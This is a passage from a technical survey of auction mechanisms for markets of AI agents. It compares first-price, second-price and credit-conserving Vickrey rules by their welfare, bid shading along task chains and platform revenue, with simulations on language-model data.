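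The strong agent's bid of 0.38 is reasonable because it wins 83% of the time and the agent doesn't know that its rival's valuation is high. Averaged over all pairs of valuations, the agent with the lower valuation wins 7.5% of the auctions, and welfare is 1.4% below the best possible. The loss is small because the strong agent usually loses to a lower valuation only when the two valuations are fairly close.

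An agent's valuation doesn't always determine its bid in equilibrium. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) describes a case in which everyone knows that one agent's valuation is exactly 1, while its rival's is uniform between 0 and 1. The first agent has to randomise, because its rival could bid slightly more than any predictable bid. In one equilibrium it bids at random between 0.50 and 0.75, and a rival with a valuation of 0.75 bids 0.67 and wins 55% of the time. If the known valuation is 2 instead of 1, there is an equilibrium in which the first agent always bids 1 and always wins, so the item always goes to the agent that values it more.

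### How much a single auction can lose

Exact equilibria are hard to compute, so theorists prove limits on the loss that hold in every equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues' survey gives the basic argument. Suppose the best agent values a state at 0.90. It could always bid half of that, 0.45. If this bid won, the agent would make a profit of 0.45. If it lost, some rival must have bid at least 0.45, so the price would already be at least that high. Either way, the profit available to the agent plus the current price is at least 0.45.

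In equilibrium the agent earns at least as much as it would by switching to this bid. Welfare is the sum of all profits and the price, so it is at least 0.45 on average, or half of the best possible. Drawing the alternative bid at random between 0 and 63% of the agent's valuation improves the guarantee to $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. This guarantee holds for any number of agents and any distribution of valuations, even if the valuations rise and fall together.

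Jin and Lu proved that if valuations are independent, the guarantee rises to $1-1/e^2$, about 86.5%, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Their worst case has one agent with a valuation of 1 and many weaker agents. Each weaker agent has little effect alone, but the highest valuation among them is sometimes as high as 0.73. The strong agent bids at most 0.46 because it usually faces little competition, so it sometimes loses to a rival with a much lower valuation.

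### What a competitive floor adds

Trivedi and colleagues argue that markets for AI agents usually do much better than the 63% guarantee, because several models tend to be nearly as good as the best one on a given task. They studied one-shot auctions, in which the platform sells each prompt once and the winner answers it, pays the platform and collects a reward. Nobody resells a prompt, so their results don't cover a chain of sales.

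The main idea is the competitive floor. Let $M$ be the highest valuation for each task, averaged over all tasks. A market has a floor at a fraction $\alpha$ of $M$ if, on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of tasks, at least $m$ agents value the task at $\alpha M$ or more.

The simplest case has two such agents on every task, so $m=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$. The winning bid then can't stay below $\alpha M$, because at least one of the two would gain by raising its bid. Welfare is therefore at least $\alpha M$, and the usual 63% guarantee applies to whatever the best agent is worth above that. Adding the two parts gives a share of

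$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%. With $\alpha=1$ it reaches 100%.

If the floor sometimes fails, bidders know that they may face no serious rival, and they shade more. The general bound subtracts a penalty for this:

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\alpha\left[\frac1e-S_m(\varepsilon)\right]_+,\qquad S_m(\varepsilon)=\Big(\varepsilon^{\,m-1}\big(m-(m-1)\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{1/m}$$

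The plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. Suppose that $m$ agents reach 90% of $M$ on 90% of tasks. With $m=2$, the penalty cancels the gain and the guarantee stays at 63%. It rises to 74% with $m=4$ and 84% with $m=16$. For two agents, the formula adds nothing once the second agent is missing on more than about 7% of tasks.

A single floor for all tasks is also crude, because hard prompts lower everyone's valuation. Trivedi and colleagues therefore give a version with a separate floor for each kind of prompt, which is never weaker than the single-floor version.

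The researchers' second route to a better guarantee relies on independent valuations. Language models' valuations aren't independent, because a hard prompt is hard for all of them. But bidders can see the prompt, and the variation it doesn't explain may be close to independent. The researchers proved that the 86.5% guarantee weakens gradually as valuations depart from independence. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's valuation, and adding a rival's valuation explained only 5 percentage points more. This test is biased toward their view, though, because they estimated every model's valuation on a prompt from its results on the same 16 similar prompts.

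### The platform's own model as a reserve price

If the platform enters its own model and openly bids that model's valuation, no outside agent can win with less. The model then works as a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller won't sell. With $V_0$ for the model's valuation and $V_{(1)}$ for the highest valuation in the market including it, welfare is at least this share of the best possible:

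$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\frac1e\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_0]}{\mathbb{E}[V_{(1)}]}$$

A house model worth 80% of the best agent on average would raise the guarantee to about 93%. Unlike the rival in the simple floor argument, it only needs to be good on average. But the platform has to bid honestly, and bidders have to believe that it does.

In simulations, the house model made little difference to average welfare, which was already about 98% of the best possible in markets that included the strongest model. It mattered more in rare bad cases. In the worst one in a thousand markets with five random rivals, welfare at an unfavourable equilibrium was 94% of the best possible with a weak house model and 96% with one in the top half of the ranking.

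The platform can also screen out weak agents before the auction. Trivedi and colleagues let a model bid on a group of prompts only if its average valuation on that group was at least a set fraction of the best model's. Cutoffs up to 0.6 left average welfare unchanged at about 99% and slightly improved the worst cases. Above 0.7, the filter began to exclude models that would have been best on some prompts. When only the group's best model could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

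### Simulated auctions among 110 models

The main test used EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning, with scored answers from many open-weight models. Trivedi and colleagues used 110 of these models. They set each model's valuation of a prompt to its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cost was about 0.03 per answer.

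Each bidder knew its own valuation and which of 20 groups the prompt belonged to, but only its rivals' typical valuations in that group. The researchers computed approximate equilibria by letting each bidder adjust repeatedly towards its best response. They also searched for an adversarial equilibrium, in which every bidder picks the response that reduces welfare most while earning at least 95% of its best possible profit.

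The auction reached 99.2% of the best possible welfare at the typical equilibrium and 98.8% at the adversarial one. Sending every prompt to the single best model reached 78.1%, and sending each group to its own best model reached 89.4%. On the group of prompts where each method did worst, the auction kept 96.0%, or 93.0% in the adversarial case, compared with 64.0% for the group-by-group choice and 6.0% for the single best model. The competitive-floor formula guaranteed 79.9% for this market, which is useful as a lower bound but far below the welfare the auction reached.

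Part of the auction's advantage over the router comes from information, because each bidder knew its valuation of the individual prompt while the router knew only the prompt's group. A real model that misjudged its chances would bid less accurately. The solver also started from truthful bids and mostly lowered them, so it may have missed worse equilibria.

With 110 bidders, there is nearly always a close rival. To see what happens with fewer, the researchers compared four groups of four models, chosen so that the best possible welfare was almost the same in each.

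| Group of four models | Runner-up's valuation below the best by | Winner shades by | Largest loss the bound allows | Loss at the adversarial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| General models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two general, two niche | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One general, three niche | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

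The last group, which paired the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B-Chat with three small or specialised models, was the only one to lose a noticeable amount of welfare. Replacing one of the weak models with a second general model brought the loss below 1%, though half the group was still weak.

In every group, the winner shaded its bid by much more than welfare fell. In the first group, for instance, the winner kept 12.3% of its valuation, while welfare fell by only 0.4%. This is reassuring for a one-shot auction, since shading only moves money from the platform to the winner unless it changes who wins. The researchers left the platform's revenue to future work, but in a chain the previous agent depends on that revenue.

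### How shading compounds along a chain

In a chain, each agent's valuation contains the next agent's bid, which is already shaded. Gemp and colleagues write an agent's bid as a fraction $\xi$ of its valuation. Without discounting, and with $c_t$ for the cost of the work at step $t$, the bids follow

$$b_t=\xi\,(b_{t+1}-c_t)$$

Suppose a five-step task pays 1.00, the work costs nothing, and every winner bids 90% of its valuation. The last agent bids 0.90, the one before it 0.81, and so on back to the first, which bids 0.59. If every winner instead bids half of its valuation, the first bid is 0.03. In the uniform example, equal agents bid 90% of their valuations in equilibrium when there are ten of them, and half when there are two.

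The effect on early agents is worse when the work costs something. In the table, each step costs 0.05, so the original task is worth 0.75 when everyone bids truthfully.

| Winner's bid as a share of its valuation | First bid, no costs | First agent's valuation, cost 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In the last row, the second agent would bid less than 0.02 for output that costs the first agent 0.05 to produce, so the first agent stays out, the task never starts, and the whole 0.75 is lost. Yet every agent bid sensibly, and each auction on its own would have picked the right winner. The one-shot guarantees therefore don't apply to the whole chain, and guarantees for sequential auctions need separate proofs.

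The percentages from EmbedLLM give only a rough sense of scale, because the simulated bidders had no resale income and agents in a chain might shade differently. If winners shaded by the similar-model group's 12.3% at each of five steps, the first bid would be 52% of the reward, before costs. With the one-sided group's 29.1%, it would be 18%.

Shading can also send a task down the wrong route, even if every agent shades by the same fraction. If the direct French-to-English translator in the French-to-Korean task cost 0.20 instead of 0.50, reaching English through Spanish would still cost 0.02, so that route would be better by 0.18.

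If all agents bid half of their valuations, English text sells for 0.49, so the direct translator values the French original at 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29. Spanish text sells for only 0.24 because the agent that buys it also shades its bid, so the French-to-Spanish translator values the original at 0.23. The direct translator wins, and welfare falls from 0.96 to 0.78, because the cheaper route passes through one more shaded sale. Equal shading keeps bids in the right order only when the competing routes have the same number of shaded sales.

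Shading also gives early agents less reason to do good work. Suppose the first of five agents can spend an extra 0.05 on a better model, which would raise the task's expected reward by 0.20. That gain reaches the first agent through four later bids. If each bid is 90% of the bidder's valuation, the first agent's resale income rises by 0.13, which more than covers the cost of the better model. If each is 50%, income rises by only about 0.01, and the agent keeps the cheaper model.

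To limit the damage from shading, the platform needs competing buyers at every step, including steps where one specialist is clearly the best. A sole buyer has no reason to bid more than the minimum, so almost nothing reaches the agents before it. Gemp and colleagues describe how this failure can spread. Upstream agents that can't cover their costs exit the market, which may leave other steps with a single buyer.

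### The same problem in supply chains

Economists have long studied a similar loss among firms that sell to one another. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) describes double marginalisation as the inefficiency that arises when several parties in a market each add their own mark-up.

*Online Learning in Supply-Chain Games* (2022) works out an example with one supplier and one retailer. The supplier sets a wholesale price, and the retailer decides how much to order before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit costs 0.20 to make and sells for 1.00. A single company that owned both firms would make 0.80 units and earn 0.32 on average. The independent supplier charges 0.60, so the retailer orders only 0.40 units, and the two firms together earn 0.24 on average. The single company therefore earns 4/3 as much as the two firms, which get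 75% of the best possible total, and these proportions are the same whatever the cost and retail price.

In numerical experiments cited in *Improved and Developed Upper Bound of Price of Anarchy* (2009), Cachon found that two-stage supply chains can have an efficiency as low as 70% to 90% under price-only contracts. Longer chains make the loss worse. According to *Price Setting on a Network* (2019), distortions accumulate as firms depend more on one another, even if every firm is fully informed and rational.

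Mark-ups in a supply chain raise the price for the final buyer, who then buys less. Shading in an agent market instead lowers the payment to the agents who did the early work. A supply chain's output can fall gradually, but a single task either gets done or doesn't. Moderate shading may therefore do no harm, while slightly more may stop the task altogether by pushing the first agent's income below its costs.

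Putting two firms under one owner removes the margin between them, and a platform can do the same by giving one agent two consecutive steps. This eliminates one sale and its shaded bid, but specialists can no longer compete for each step separately.

### Economy of Minds: first-price payments without shading

Agents cannot shade their bids in Qi and colleagues' system, Economy of Minds, which fixes each agent's bid just above the best rival bid when the agent enters. Selection among agents takes the place of strategic bidding.

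Suppose acting in a certain state is worth 0.90 to the best available kind of agent, counting its resale income, and the current winner has a fixed bid of 0.60. It earns 0.30 each time it wins. Profitable agents get rich, and the system makes new agents by modifying the prompts of rich ones. A newcomer with similar abilities enters at 0.62 and takes over the work, the next enters at 0.64, and the winning bid climbs towards 0.90. An agent that enters at 0.92 loses 0.02 on average each time it wins, until it goes bankrupt and the system removes it.

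Qi and colleagues proved that in the long run the highest surviving bid is at most the best agent's value and is below it by no more than the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. The theorem requires that the same kind of state keeps coming up, that payoffs don't drift over time, and that strong newcomers keep appearing whenever the winning bid is too low, which is a form of competition at every step. Bids are also a coarse approximation of value because each agent makes the same bid in every state it wins, and the periodic rent keeps bids slightly below value.

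The researchers also tried bids written by the language model, one constant bid for all agents, and Holland's rule of bidding in proportion to wealth. The frozen bids worked best, and the researchers link this result to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

In training on mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, improved its accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent with the same model. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without the process that replaces failed agents with corrected versions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from replacing failed agents, with a smaller contribution from the auctions.

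Gemp and colleagues point out that the agents in this system are not economic actors, because none of them adjusts its behaviour to earn more. An outside owner in an open market would have a reason to do so. The incumbent that earns 0.30 per win could wait for a challenger to enter at 0.62 and then bid 0.63. It would keep most of its profit, and the seller would receive 0.27 less than the state is worth.

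## Bidding under credit-conserving Vickrey: truthful bids on a reduced value

Under the first-price rule, agents early in a chain can earn too little because every buyer shades its bid. Credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV) removes the reason to shade, since the buyer pays a rival's bid instead of its own. But the seller receives only that rival's bid, so early agents can still earn too little even when every bid is truthful.

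### Why a short-sighted agent still bids its valuation

Under CCV, the winner's profit is the reward plus the second-highest bid at the next step, minus the second-highest bid at this one. A short-sighted agent takes the next auction as given, and its own bid doesn't set the price it pays, so Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding still applies. Gemp and colleagues let their first-price bidders learn how far to shade their bids, but had their CCV bidders always bid their full valuation.

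Deleting weakly dominated bids from the last auction backwards also works as it does under the second-price rule, and it leaves only truthful bids.

The valuations are lower, however. In the report-writing example, the file brings in 0.70 instead of 0.90, so researcher A's valuation of the original state falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and researcher B's from 0.75 to 0.55. A still wins because both valuations fall by 0.20.

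Credit-conserving Vickrey in effect replaces the highest next bid in the Bellman equation with the second-highest. Each agent therefore truthfully bids what its work will earn, but those earnings depend on what the next runner-up would pay, not on what the state is worth to the next winner.

One advantage of this is that a single overbidder can't create a bubble. When writer G is the only buyer for researcher F's file, F receives nothing under CCV, even if G bids 3.00. Inflating the seller's income takes two high bids, and the winner pays the increase.

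### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose agents A and B compete to do the first piece of work on a task, and the work costs nothing. Two agents could finish the task from A's output, which they value at 0.90 and 0.10. Two others could finish it from B's output, which they value at 0.50 and 0.48. The best plan is for A to work first and sell its output to the agent that values it at 0.90.

| Rule | A's resale income | B's resale income | First winner | Price it pays | Welfare |
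|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCV | 0.10 | 0.48 | B | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second-price | 0.90 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| First-price, valuations known | about 0.10 | about 0.48 | B | about 0.10 | 0.50 |

Under CCV, A can't correct the mistake by bidding more. To beat B's bid of 0.48, it would have to pay 0.48 for a state that brings in 0.10. The possible loss from the mistake has no limit, since A would still expect 0.10 for its output even if the strong buyer valued it at 900. The second-price rule leads to the right choice because the platform adds 0.80 to A's sale.

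First-price bidding leads to the same mistake as CCV when bidders know each other's valuations. The strong buyer has to beat only 0.10, so it bids 0.11, and A expects no more than that. Agents can also learn to bid this way. In one of Gemp and colleagues' methods, a bidder lowers its bid after a win and raises it after a loss, aiming to just match its strongest rival's bid. The better it learns, the closer the seller's income gets to what it would be under CCV.

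First-price bidders who are unsure about their rivals can do better. If each buyer thinks the best rival bid is equally likely to be anything between zero and its own valuation, it bids half its valuation. A's output then sells for 0.45 and B's for 0.25. A wins the first auction, and welfare is 0.90.

### The same mistake in online advertising

Advertising exchanges once had a similar problem. Each exchange ran a second-price auction among its own advertisers and passed only the resulting price to the website selling the space, which compared the exchanges' prices. Digiday's *How second-price auctioning can create headaches for publishers* describes one exchange with bids of $14 and $4 and another with bids of $25 and $2. The first exchange wins at $4.01, and the advertiser offering $25 loses.

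In a model with two exchanges and four advertisers, Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi (2019, *First-price Auctions in Online Display Advertising*) found that once websites compare exchanges side by side, both exchanges switch to first-price auctions in the only equilibrium. The industry followed this pattern. Exchanges began experimenting with first-price auctions in 2017, and all the major ones had switched by the end of 2019. Google switched its exchange but kept second-price auctions for its own ad space, such as YouTube, where no intermediary passes a price along.

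The same switch would not fix a market of short-sighted agents. Advertisers on every exchange bid for the same space at the same time, so the $25 advertiser has a reason to beat the $14 one. But in the agent market, the platform chooses between A and B before anyone bids on their output. The strong buyer would have to plan ahead to see that bidding low would make A lose the job.

### Adding a duplicate of the strong buyer

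If the platform enters a duplicate of the strong buyer, the top two bids for A's output are both 0.90. Under CCV, A now expects 0.90, outbids B and pays 0.48. Under the second-price rule, A wins as before, and its sale no longer needs a top-up. Under the first-price rule, the two equal buyers bid each other up to about 0.90, so A wins too. Welfare is 0.90 under all three rules.

CCV doesn't need an exact copy here. Any second buyer that values A's output above 0.48 would be enough for A to win.

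But extra competition in the wrong place can reduce welfare. Suppose the bids for B's output were 0.50 and 0.05. A would win under CCV, with a valuation of 0.10 against B's 0.05, and welfare would be 0.90. If the platform then duplicated B's best buyer but not A's, B's valuation would rise to 0.50, B would win, and welfare would fall to 0.50. Chang and colleagues avoid this by duplicating every agent. A platform that recruits extra agents only where they are easy to find could lower welfare.

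In the follow-up paper *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) built the duplicate into the agent, which bids twice using the same parameters. This suits a platform that runs all the agents itself. An outside owner would want to make its second bid zero, because that bid can only raise the price it pays.

### The Duality example

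Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 how CCV can fail permanently in a small simulated world called Duality. In the first state, one agent can stay and earn 0.30 (a reward of 0.50 less 0.20), while another can move to the second state and earn 0.50. In the second state, the only worthwhile move leads back to the first and also earns 0.50. Cycling between the states therefore earns 0.50 a step, compared with 0.30 for staying.

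Only one agent has any reason to buy the second state, so the runner-up bids zero and whoever sells that state receives nothing. Leaving the first state is therefore worth only the immediate reward, and the agent that leaves it bids 0.50.

The staying agent sells the first state back into the same auction, where the leaving agent is the runner-up and its bid of 0.50 sets the resale price. Staying is therefore worth 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, more than the leaving agent's bid of 0.50. The staying agent wins, pays 0.50, collects 0.30 and resells the state to itself for 0.50, making a profit of 0.30. The next auction is identical, so the market stays in the loop and earns 0.30 a step instead of 0.50.

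With discounting, the staying agent's bid is $r_1+\gamma r_0$, where $r_1$ is the reward for staying and $r_0$ the reward for leaving. It beats the leaving agent's bid of $r_0$ when

$$r_0<\frac{r_1}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards of 0.50 and 0.30, this condition holds for any discount factor above 0.4. The loop is worse than cycling whenever $r_1$ is below the average of the two rewards in the cycle, but the condition for staying in the loop doesn't include the reward for returning from the second state. Even if that reward were 500, the market would stay in the loop, because the sole buyer in the second state would keep the whole amount.

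Adding duplicate agents corrects the bids. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.50 per step forever is worth 50, and with duplicates each state sells for that amount. Leaving is worth 0.50 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.0 and staying is worth 0.30 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.8, so the agent that leaves wins the auction.

Chang and colleagues also trained agents to bid in this world, with five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned to cycle when there were duplicates, but without them the market could get stuck in the loop. The correct bids differ by only 0.4%, so fairly small learning errors could still reverse their order.

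### When CCV does no harm

After one resale, an agent's valuation under credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV) is its true valuation minus the gap between the top two bids for its output. In the two-route example, A's true valuation is 0.40 higher than B's, but the gap is 0.80 for A's output and only 0.02 for B's. A's valuation under CCV is therefore 0.38 lower than B's.

CCV is therefore harmless when the top two valuations are close at every step, since there is little to deduct. It also picks the right agent when every route has an equally strong runner-up, because the deductions cancel, as they do for the two researchers in the report-writing example.

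"Equally strong" here means that the gaps are equal in money. Suppose the runner-up values each output at half of what the winner does, so the bids are 0.90 and 0.45 for A's output and 0.50 and 0.25 for B's. If the work is free, A still wins. If A's work costs 0.30, A's true valuation is 0.60 and B's is 0.50, but their CCV valuations are 0.15 and 0.25, so B wins.

The routes also need the same number of sales, because each sale deducts another gap between the winner and the runner-up. Suppose this gap is 0.20 at every sale in the French-to-Korean task, and a direct French-to-English translator costs 0.20. English text sells for 0.78, so the direct translator values the French original at 0.58. Spanish text sells for 0.57, so the French-to-Spanish translator values the original at 0.56. The direct translator wins, and welfare is 0.78 instead of the 0.96 that the route through Spanish would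 give.

If the work costs nothing and there is no discounting, we can bound the welfare loss. If the second-highest bid is at least a share $\rho$ of the highest at every state along the best route, each resale passes back at least that share, so with $k$ resales the first winning bid is at least $\rho^k$ of the best possible welfare. Welfare is at least the first winning bid, because no truthful buyer pays more than it expects to get back. With four resales and second-highest bids within 5% of the highest, welfare is at least 81% of the best possible.

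The table gives a rough estimate of how much value CCV would pass back, based on the groups of four language models that Trivedi and colleagues compared. It applies each group's average gap, and its average shading under the first-price rule, to five consecutive sales with no costs.

| Group of four models | Runner-up's valuation below the best by | First sale price under CCV, as a share of the reward | First sale price under the first-price rule |
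|---|---|---|---|
| Similar general models | 7.7% | 67% | 52% |
| General models with different strengths | 17.1% | 39% | 33% |
| Two general, two niche | 15.9% | 42% | 28% |
| One general, three niche | 35.6% | 11% | 18% |

CCV passes back more than the first-price rule in three of the four groups. It passes back less in the group with one strong model. There, the first-price winner shades its bid by 29.1%, which is less than the gap to its nearest rival, because it has no exact information about how weak its rivals are on a given prompt.

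All of these conditions assume that the runner-up bids its valuation, but an agent that expects to lose has little reason to do so. If estimating a state's value uses any resources, the agent is better off not bidding. Its absence lowers the winner's price, which reduces the seller's income under CCV but not under the second-price rule. An exact duplicate is also an unreliable runner-up, because it earns nothing even when it wins.

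The platform could fill this role by entering its own model and bidding that model's valuation, as Trivedi and colleagues suggest for first-price auctions. In the two-route example, a house model that valued A's output at 0.60 would raise A's expected income from 0.10 to 0.60. A would win the first auction, and the strong buyer would pay the 0.60, so the platform would not need to add money.

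## Checking the accounts: revenue, top-ups and why no rule has every virtue

An early agent receives more for its output under the second-price rule than under CCV or the first-price rule, and the platform pays the difference. In a simple chain, this leaves early agents no better off and the platform no worse off, because the platform sells the task in the first auction and agents bid more for it when they expect a top-up later.

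### A ledger for two steps

In the report-writing task, which pays 1.00, researchers A and B have costs of 0.05 and 0.15, and writers C and D have costs of 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose all agents know these costs, a customer funds the reward, and the platform keeps the opening price, which the first winner pays. Under the first-price rule, an agent that knows its rival's valuation bids just enough to beat it, by a fraction of a cent that the table omits.

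| | Second-price | CCV | First-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's winning bid for the task | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| A pays the platform | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C's winning bid for the file | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C pays | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A receives | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Platform's top-up | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **A's profit** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **C's profit** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Platform's net income** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

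The last three rows add up to 0.85, the welfare of the task. Under the second-price rule, the extra 0.20 that the file brings in raises both A's and B's bids, and B's bid sets the price A pays. The platform therefore collects an extra 0.20 in the first auction and pays it out in the second.

### The same result for longer chains

The equality holds for a chain of any length if all the agents at a step would produce the same next state. This is derived below from the payment rules, not taken from a published theorem. Let $R$ be the final reward, $T$ the number of steps, $c_t$ the lowest cost at step $t$, and $c'_t$ the runner-up's cost at that step.

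Under CCV, and under the first-price rule with known costs, the price at each step is the runner-up's valuation. That is the next price minus the runner-up's cost, so each step back along the chain lowers the price by $c'_t$. The platform keeps the opening price:

$$p_1=R-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c'_t$$

Under the second-price rule, the seller receives the winner's full valuation, so each step back lowers the top valuation only by the winner's own cost. The top valuation in the first auction is $R-\sum c_t$, and the winner pays $c'_1-c_1$ less than that. At each later step the platform pays a top-up of $c'_t-c_t$. Its net income is

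$$R-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c'_t-c_t)=R-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c'_t$$

Under every rule, the platform nets the reward minus the runners-up's costs, which here is 1.00 − 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.55. An agent that never wins can therefore raise the platform's income. For example, a third writer with a cost of 0.20 would still lose to C, but it would raise the platform's income to 0.65 and reduce C's profit to 0.10.

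The derivation also requires every runner-up to value the state at zero or more. When the reward is small, some runners-up would lose money by bidding, and the accounts no longer match.

| Final reward | Best possible welfare | Platform's net, second-price | Platform's net, CCV | Welfare under CCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

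With a reward of 0.20, D wouldn't bid for the file, so A would get nothing for it under CCV and the task would never start. The first-price rule with known costs gives the same results as CCV. Under the second-price rule the market completes every task worth doing, but the platform loses money on the marginal ones. A platform that handles many tasks could cover those losses from the profitable ones.

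### When agents know only their own costs

If agents don't know their rivals' costs, first-price and second-price auctions can produce quite different prices in a single sale, but the average price is the same under the conditions of the revenue equivalence theorem.

Vickrey proved the result for uniformly distributed valuations in 1961. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper for that year's economics prize, Roger Myerson later extended it to any auction in which the bidder with the highest valuation wins. The result requires that bidders care only about their average profit and draw their valuations from the same distribution, and that a bidder with the lowest possible valuation pays nothing on average. Another paper called *Asymmetric Auctions*, by Maskin and Riley (2000), also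 lists independent valuations and the absence of collusion among the assumptions.

If an agent's valuation rises by 0.01, it gains an extra 0.01 each time it wins, and adjusting its bid adds almost nothing more. Its average profit at each valuation therefore depends only on its chance of winning at that valuation and below. Two rules that always select the same winner create the same welfare and leave bidders with the same average profits, so the seller's average income must also be the same.

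Brown University's *Order Statistics and Revenue Equivalence* (2025) works through the uniform case, with $n$ agents and valuations between 0 and 1. The highest valuation averages $n/(n+1)$. First-price bidders bid $(n-1)/n$ of their valuations, so the average price is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

CCV is an ordinary second-price auction, so the seller receives the second-highest valuation. That valuation also averages $(n-1)/(n+1)$, so the seller earns the same on average under CCV as under the first-price rule. Under the second-price rule with a top-up, the seller instead receives the highest valuation, and the platform's top-up averages $1/(n+1)$.

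| Number of agents | Average price the buyer pays, all three rules | Seller's average income, second-price | Average top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The two payments are equal only on average. If two agents value a state at 0.90 and 0.20, the first-price buyer pays 0.45 and the CCV buyer pays 0.20. If the lower valuation is 0.80 instead, the first-price buyer still pays 0.45, but the CCV buyer pays 0.80.

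The chain result also holds when costs are private. Suppose a task pays 1.00 and has three steps, each with two agents whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.30. The lower cost averages 0.10 and the higher 0.20. Under CCV or the first-price rule, the average price is 0.80 at the last step, 0.60 at the middle one and 0.40 at the first. Under the second-price rule, the platform collects an average of 0.60 in the first auction and pays two top-ups averaging 0.10 each, so it keeps 0.40, the same as under the other two rules.

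### Unequal agents

Agents in a real market rarely draw their valuations from the same distribution. Maskin and Riley give three examples with one weak and one strong bidder.

| Weak bidder's valuation | Strong bidder's valuation | Average first-price revenue | Average second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | always 2 | at most 0.50 | 1.00 |

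In the first example, the strong bidder gains so much from winning that it bids 1 to make sure it wins, although its rival's valuation averages only 0.50. The second example is the pair for which first-price bidding lowers welfare by 1.4%, but the seller receives 6% more under first-price bidding than under CCV.

The third example resembles a market where the only rival can help with only half the tasks. The strong bidder could win half the time by bidding near zero and earn 1 on average, so it never bids above 1. A weak bidder that values the item at 2 can then win by bidding slightly more than 1. Together the two bidders keep at least 1.50 of the 2.00 available.

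Later work has found no simple revenue ranking of the two auctions. Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci (2025), in *Asymmetric Auctions with Discretely Distributed Valuations*, solved the case of two unequal bidders with three possible valuations and found that the second-price auction often earns more. Kirkegaard (2016), in *Ranking Asymmetric Auctions with Several Bidders*, showed that the ranking can depend on the reserve price and the number of bidders, although the first-price auction always earns more over some range of reserve prices.

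In *Asymmetric Auctions with Resale*, Hafalir and Krishna (2008) found a general revenue ranking for two unequal bidders. If the winner can offer to resell the item to the loser at a price the winner chooses, the first-price auction earns more on average than the second-price auction. An agent market could allow this by letting a winner resell a state without working on it, but ordinary resale in the chain is different because the seller has already worked on the state.

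Maskin and Riley report that the first-price auction earns more when bidders dislike risk, since a higher bid works like insurance against losing. An agent with a small budget may therefore shade its bids less than the formulas predict.

### Different routes and missing rivals

The platform's accounts also change when agents at the same step would produce different states. In the two-route example, A's output attracts bids of 0.90 and 0.10, B's output attracts bids of 0.50 and 0.48, and the work is free.

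| Rule | Winner | Opening price | Top-up | Platform's net | Agents' total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | A | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| CCV | B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second-price rule creates 0.40 more value than CCV and costs the platform 0.40 more, so the agents gain 0.80. A platform that considered only its own income would choose CCV here, even though it leads to the worse route.

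Steps with a single buyer are even more expensive. If writer D leaves the report-writing market, C pays nothing for the file under the second-price rule, and the platform pays A the full 0.90. The opening price is still 0.75, so the platform loses 0.15. Under CCV the file sells for nothing, so A can't cover its cost and the task never starts.

Gemp and colleagues measured a top-up of this kind in their translation market, where only one agent could use the Spanish text. The platform had to pay $0.88 for one sale in a task with a $1.00 reward. They call such subsidies "theoretically unbounded", which holds even when no agent overbids. In a five-step chain with free work, a reward of 1.00 and one agent per step, every agent values its state at 1.00 and pays nothing for it. The platform collects no opening price and pays four top-ups of 1.00 each for a task worth 1.00.

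With competition, top-ups are much smaller. If the gaps that Trivedi and colleagues found between the best and second-best language models carried over to a chain, a state worth 0.90 would need an average top-up of about 0.07 among similar general models and about 0.32 in a group with one strong general model and three weaker specialists.

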